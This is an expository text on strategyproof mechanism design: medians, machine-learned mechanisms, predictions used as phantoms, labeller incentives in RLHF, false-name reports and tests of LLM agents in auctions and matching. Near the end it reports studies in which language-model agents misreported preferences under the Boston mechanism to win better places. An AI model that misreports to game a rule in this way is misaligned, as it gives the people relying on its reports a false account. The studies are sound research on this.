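Miyashita, Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Simplicity, Efficiency, and Equal Treatment in Random Assignment*, keep obvious strategyproofness and weaken the other two axioms. If there are as many objects as agents, they need only require that no two agents ever prefer each other's objects. If there are more objects than agents, they also require non-wastefulness, meaning that no agent prefers an object that nobody has taken.

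In place of symmetry, they require that exchanging the objects of two agents with the same ranking never change the probability of a complete allocation. This is stricter than giving both agents the same probability of getting each object. Suppose all three agents rank the flats A, B, C, and a lottery chooses with equal probability among the allocations ABC, BCA and CAB, where the letters are the flats of agents 1, 2 and 3 in order. Each agent gets each flat with probability 1/3, but exchanging the first two agents' flats turns ABC into BAC, which the lottery never chooses. If the axiom required only equal probabilities for each agent, mechanisms other than random priority would also satisfy the axioms.

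## Using the results where AI systems predict, report or are being shaped

Under Moulin's min-max form, choosing a strategyproof mechanism on a line means choosing one number a(S) for each group S of agents. If a designer has data on where agents tend to live, a computer can search for numbers that keep the expected distance low.

### Mechanisms found by machine learning

Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes proposed two neural networks for this kind of search in 2018. *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes one of them, MoulinNet, as a monotone network that learns generalised medians. It takes the members of S, encoded as a string of zeros and ones, and returns a(S). Because the network is monotone, a(S) never rises when S gains a member, as the min-max form requires. MoulinNet is therefore strategyproof even before training, so training only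 has to reduce the distances.

The other network, RegretNet, can represent many more mechanisms. Its training penalises *regret*, the amount an agent could gain by lying, averaged over sampled lists of reports. This makes the regret small but does not guarantee that it is zero.

With several facilities, a designer can use a separate generalised median for each. A lie can only move each facility further from the agent who lies, so it never shortens the trip to the nearest one. Some strategyproof mechanisms fall outside this family, such as the two-leftmost mechanism, where raising a report can lower the position of the second facility. This cannot happen with a generalised median.

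*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for mechanisms. The method keeps a population of mechanisms, each written as a short Python function, and repeatedly prompts the model to combine or modify them. A mechanism's score is its average distance on 1,000 sampled lists of reports, plus 1 if its regret exceeds a small tolerance. Distances on [0, 1] are at most 1, so a mechanism that fails the regret test ranks behind those that pass.

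The table gives some of their results for five agents with uniformly distributed favourites, when the planner counts one agent's distance five times. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | One facility | Two facilities | Four facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoulinNet | 0.149 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| RegretNet | 0.150 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Language-model search | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Best sites, ignoring strategyproofness | 0.149 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

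With one facility, the agent who counts five times outweighs the other four together, so the best site is always that agent's favourite. The best dictatorship also has an average of 0.149, so two of the searches matched a dictator. This is not an error in the searches, because the planner's weights had already given up anonymity. A designer who wants one facility and all three axioms has far fewer parameters to search. For ten agents, the min-max form has 1,024 parameters, but an anonymous and efficient mechanism has only nine phantoms.

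A mechanism with a small regret can also give people a real incentive to lie. With four facilities and normally distributed favourites, the language-model search returned a mechanism with an average distance of 0.00247, the same as the best sites when strategyproofness is not required. Its regret was only 0.00063, but that is about a quarter of the average distance.

Sampling can miss incentives to misreport. Thach and colleagues examined a mechanism that the search had found for five agents and two facilities. It splits the agents into a left and a right half and builds at the weighted median of each. They say it is strategyproof in that setting but give a counterexample with six agents. On a street from 0 to 13, suppose agents at 0, 1 and 10 have weight 5, and agents at 11, 12 and 13 have weight 1. The facilities go to 1 and 12. If the agent at 10 reports 11.5, it joins the right half,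 where its weight decides the median. The second facility moves to 11.5, and the agent's distance falls from 2 to 1.5. They could find this flaw because the mechanism was a readable program, whereas a neural network with zero regret on every sample would have been much harder to check.

In one of their searches for lotteries on road networks, Rogowski and Dziubiński require that an agent's expected distance never falls as its report moves away from its true location along a shortest path. This condition, which they call *strong strategyproofness*, is stronger than ordinary strategyproofness. The search mixes simple deterministic rules, with probabilities that vary linearly with the reports, so the condition becomes a finite list of linear constraints. Every deterministic, strategyproof and onto mechanism on a network satisfies the condition, so among onto mechanisms, requiring it instead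 of ordinary strategyproofness can exclude only lotteries. For three agents on a loop, this search gave a numerical ratio of about 1.072, compared with the 1.10747 that their exact program certified for another lottery.

### Predictions as phantoms

A designer may also have a prediction of the best site for a particular group, for example from past data. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022), by Agrawal and colleagues, introduced strategyproof mechanisms that use such predictions. A mechanism is *α-consistent* if its approximation ratio is at most α whenever the prediction is correct, and *β-robust* if the ratio is at most β however wrong the prediction is.

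Their mechanism for minimising the longest journey on a line builds the facility at the predicted site if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise at the nearer of the two. This is Moulin's median with all n − 1 phantoms at the prediction, so it satisfies all three axioms. It is 1-consistent and 2-robust.

Suppose three agents are at 20, 30 and 80. Placing the facility at 50 minimises the longest journey, which is then 30. A prediction of 50 puts the facility there. A prediction of 10 puts it at 20, and the longest journey is 60, twice the minimum. No deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a longest journey of less than twice the minimum, so using the prediction does not worsen the worst-case guarantee.

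The guarantees change if the designer measures utility instead of distance. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, Walsh (2025) studies the utility of the worst-off agent, again defined as 1 minus distance. If two agents are at 0 and 1 and the prediction is 0, the facility goes to 0 and the agent at 1 has a utility of 0. A facility at 0.5 would give both agents 0.5, so the ratio has no upper limit. Walsh fixes this by moving any prediction below γ up to γ and any above 1 − γ down to 1 − γ.

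| Limit γ | Lowest utility: consistent, robust | Longest journey: consistent, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, no limit | 1, 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.17, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

The general formulas for the lowest utility are (2 − γ)/(2 − 2γ) and (1 + γ)/(2γ). At γ = 0.5 the mechanism ignores the prediction. A positive γ makes the guarantee for the longest journey look much worse, but only because of cases like two agents at 0 and 0.1. With γ = 0.25, the facility goes to 0.1 instead of 0.05, but nobody travels more than a tenth of the street. A moderate γ therefore seems sensible on a bounded interval.

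Moulin's theorem assumes that the phantoms don't depend on the reports. This assumption can fail if a forecaster sets the phantoms using the same people's earlier reports. Suppose two agents at 20 and 80 choose a site every year with one phantom, which starts at 50 and then moves each year to the average of the previous year's reports. With honest reports, the facility is at 50 in both of the first two years. If the agent at 80 reports 100 in the first year, the facility still goes to 50, but the phantom moves to 60. The second year's facility is then at 60, which is 10 closer to that agent.

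In the plane, a natural extension places n − 1 phantoms at the prediction's coordinate on each axis. The facility then goes to the point nearest the prediction in the smallest axis-parallel box containing the reports. The mechanism is still anonymous and strategyproof. When the aim is to minimise the longest journey, a correct prediction is the centre of the smallest circle around the reports. This centre lies in their convex hull and therefore in the box, so the mechanism builds there and is 1-consistent. If the circle has radius r, the box fits in a square whose corners are √2 · r from the centre. Whatever the prediction, nobody travels more than (1 + √2)r, or about 2.41 times the minimum.

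The mechanism isn't Pareto efficient, though, because finite phantoms can lead to inefficient outcomes in the plane. These occur only when the prediction is wrong, since a correct prediction lies in the convex hull. A planner who trusts the prediction may accept that risk.

A planner who requires all three axioms can make very little use of a prediction. When the number of agents is odd, the theorem for the plane permits only coordinate-wise medians for each fixed prediction, so the prediction can influence only the direction of the axes.

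Walsh extends the approach to two facilities with strategyproof mechanisms that use two predictions, and *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (2024) extends it to lotteries.

### People's feedback as votes on a model

Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. When people disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, and someone who knows this may exaggerate their own.

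Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers' incentive to misreport their preferences. Each of k labellers has a weight for each of d features of an answer, such as its length or politeness, and values an answer at the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average value across labellers. They proved that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating their weight on a feature that nobody cares about.

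They also proved that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies because labellers may rank answers in any order. The theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose each of ten labellers gives a different favourite answer a value of 1, a shared compromise answer 0.9, and every other answer 0. Following one labeller gives an average of 0.1, while the compromise gives 0.9.

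To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set each feature independently, within fixed limits. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from the comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate of those medians.

If the estimates were exact, this method would be a series of majority votes. The best behaviour for the median weights sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. So each feature goes to the end that most labellers prefer, as in the vote between the two ends of a street. Exaggerating a weight changes nothing, and reversing its sign can only move the feature away from the end the labeller prefers. Real estimates contain errors, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. If each labeller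 makes n comparisons, a labeller can gain at most an amount roughly proportional to √(d/n) by lying.

The assumption that features are independent is essential, because without it a labeller can gain by misreporting. Suppose there are two features and making an answer stronger in one leaves less room for the other, so the possible behaviours form a disc of radius 1. Two labellers report weights of (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the third has true weights of (1, 1). If the third labeller reports them truthfully, the medians are (1, 0.5), and the best behaviour under those median weights gives that labeller a value of about 1.34. If the third labeller instead reports (0.5, 1), the medians become (0.5, 0.5) and that labeller's value rises to about 1.41.

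Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best average value by two terms, roughly √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The first comes from using the median instead of the average. They show that it shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but this relies on the median weights approaching the average weights, which doesn't happen if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60 out of 100 labellers mildly want longer answers (a weight of 0.1) and 40 strongly want shorter ones (a weight of −1). The median weight is 0.1, which favours longer answers, but the average is −0.34, which favours shorter ones. Adding more labellers in the same proportions leaves both unchanged.

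In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption about independent features. They summarise a model by its *impact*, a list of numbers measuring how much its choices between pairs of answers tend to favour each feature. Under linear preferences, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the achievable impacts form a convex set. As in the proofs above, a mechanism is then strategyproof exactly when each person gets the best impact in their option set.

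Two kinds of mechanism in their paper are strategyproof and unanimous:

- *Voting by issues* decides each question that the model will face by a vote in which gaining support never makes an answer less likely.
- *Random dictatorship* follows a randomly chosen person. A single model can reproduce its average impact, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by answering at random with suitable probabilities.

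Neither majority voting on each feature nor a random dictator guarantees efficiency. Suppose three people are choosing whether a model should use jokes, caveats and bullet points. Each strongly dislikes a different one (weight −3) and mildly likes the other two (weight 1 each). A person's payoff is the sum of their weights for the features the model uses, minus the sum of their weights for those it doesn't. Majority voting adopts all three features, which gives each person 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Rejecting all three would give each person +1. A random dictator gives each person −1/3 on average. As with medians in the plane, unanimity is easier to guarantee than efficiency.

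According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. If labellers never err, the training questions match the ones the model later faces, and each labeller has a fixed share of every question, training on the pooled labels has the same effect as a random dictatorship. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), by contrast, reports that pooled training works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives each voter ranks below it, and that annotators can have reasons to misreport. The two results concern different uses of the reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result covers a model that answers at random with the trained probabilities. If a developer instead always picks the highest-scoring answer, a labeller may gain by misreporting to change which of the top two answers wins.

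Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the welfare loss from any fixed random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case, because such a rule ignores how strongly people feel, as in the example of long and short answers. They also estimated real preferences from four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in each. On the language-model data, with 2,387 annotators, it still left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did pooled RLHF and a developer maximising total welfare. These experiments measure the welfare lost under a strategyproof rule if everyone is honest, and don't test whether annotators lie.

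Moulin's theorem arguably has little to do with preferences over text, which are seldom single-peaked. Someone may like a very formal answer or a very casual one and dislike anything in between. The work on RLHF assumes linear preferences instead, but these are restrictive too, since a person who likes longer answers must always want them longer still. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that a developer can add features, such as the square of the length, which allows someone to prefer a medium length. This works for voting by issues, but not for the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because a developer can't set length and squared length independently. The guarantees of voting by issues still depend on how well the features capture people's preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the size of the resulting error to future work.

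Another objection is that the labels may not express anyone's settled wishes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. A strategyproof mechanism gives people no reason to misstate their views, but it can't help if those views aren't stable. The paper suggests using each person's consistency to measure how much their labels mean. That would depart from anonymity, because some people's reports would count for more than others'.

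Payments are another way to encourage honest labels. Hao (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cites several proposals of this kind, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Agents that file several reports

An anonymous rule treats all reports alike, so it treats people equally only if each person files one report. Software that acts for someone online may be able to file many. Suppose three people at 30, 40 and 50 place a bus stop at the median of the reported locations, and the person at 50 files three reports of 50. The reports are then 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, and the stop moves from 40 to 50.

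A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if no agent can gain by filing several reports instead of one. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo studied this property in mechanism design without money in 2011. We can use Moulin's theorem to work out which of his medians are false-name-proof.

Suppose a mechanism satisfies the three axioms for every number of reports, and no agent can gain by filing extra reports. Let a be the outcome when one agent at 0 and one at 1 each file one report. If the agent at 1 files n − 1 reports instead, the outcome cannot rise above a, and if the agent at 0 does so, it cannot fall below a. With n reports in total, these two outcomes are respectively the highest and the lowest of the n − 1 phantoms. All the phantoms must therefore be at a, whatever the number of reports.

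Conversely, such a mechanism is false-name-proof. Its outcome depends only on the lowest and highest reports. Extra reports can only widen this range, and an agent can already widen it as far as it likes with one report. With the phantoms at 45 in the example, the stop goes to 45 no matter how many reports the person at 50 files.

Requiring that no agent can gain by filing extra reports rules out both the ordinary median and the uniform median. With reports of 0, 0 and 1, the uniform median gives 1/3, but the agent at 1 can raise this to 3/5 by reporting 1 three times. Agrawal and colleagues' mechanism meets the requirement because all its phantoms are at the prediction.

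The drawback is that the number of people on each side no longer matters. If nine people are at 10, one is at 90, and the phantoms are at 45, the stop goes to 45. The total distance is then 360, compared with 80 at the median. In the plane, no mechanism satisfies the three axioms and is false-name-proof. When all the agents are on one straight line, the coordinate-wise median is the ordinary median along that line, and extra reports can shift it. A town that can check identities should do so and keep the median.

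The results for networks are more complicated. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) gives an example in which someone moves the facility by adding a false report to an honest one. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) studies which networks allow a mechanism that is both efficient and false-name-proof. Rogowski and Dziubiński mention that Okada, Todo and Yokoo used SAT solvers on this problem to obtain both mechanisms and impossibility results.

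Agents that belong to different people can also work together, for example if one company runs them all. Medians on a line are group strategyproof, which protects against this, but the coordinate-wise median in the plane is not.

### Whether language models report honestly

Under a strategyproof mechanism, telling the truth is the best strategy, but a language model reporting for someone may still misreport. As of late 2026, there seem to be no published experiments on language models and median rules; the available ones use auctions and matching.

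In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) gave four models private values between 0 and 49 dollars and compared sealed bidding with an auction in which the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The table gives the average difference between the bid and the true value, in dollars.

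| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Both auctions are strategyproof, but only the rising-price auction is obviously strategyproof. In a matching task where students rank schools, briefly explaining why honesty is safe also cut the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that asked the models to think about their opponents' beliefs or plan ahead made their decisions worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose older models because they still made mistakes, and report that more capable models were already close to truthful.

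In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would benefit it.

- Under random priority, 99% to 100% of the reports were truthful, compared with 40% to 60% in earlier experiments with people.
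- Under deferred acceptance, a strategyproof method for assigning students to schools, about 95% were truthful in two settings where people had managed about 55%.
- Under the Boston mechanism, which is not strategyproof, the models often misreported, and those that did often got a better place.
- Under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof but harder to follow, Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time.

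The results for the Boston mechanism are the best argument for strategyproofness here, because they show that models exploit a rule that rewards lying. The results for top trading cycles show that strategyproofness isn't always enough. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a larger gap between two models in the same strategyproof mechanism. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 8B's in only one. Llama 4 Scout had looked less truthful in an earlier run because the program that extracted the bids sometimes picked up the wrong number from the model's answer.

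The median may be one of the harder rules to recognise as safe, because it is not obviously strategyproof when agents submit a location. Depending on the other reports, an agent at 30 may see the stop go to 100 after reporting honestly, or to 30 after reporting 80. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could help test whether models recognise the median as safe. It lists every ballot a model could cast in a small election and computes which ones would benefit it. The benchmark covers five manipulable voting rules. One of its measures is how often a model casts an insincere ballot when no lie can help, which is always the case under a median with single-peaked preferences.

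All these experiments give the model its preferences. An agent that reports for a real person has to work them out, and strategyproofness doesn't help with that. But the medians limit the effect of its mistakes. If an agent misstates its user's favourite place by 5, clamping keeps the outcome from moving by more than 5. Even if every agent errs by up to 5 in the same direction, a median with fixed phantoms moves by at most 5.
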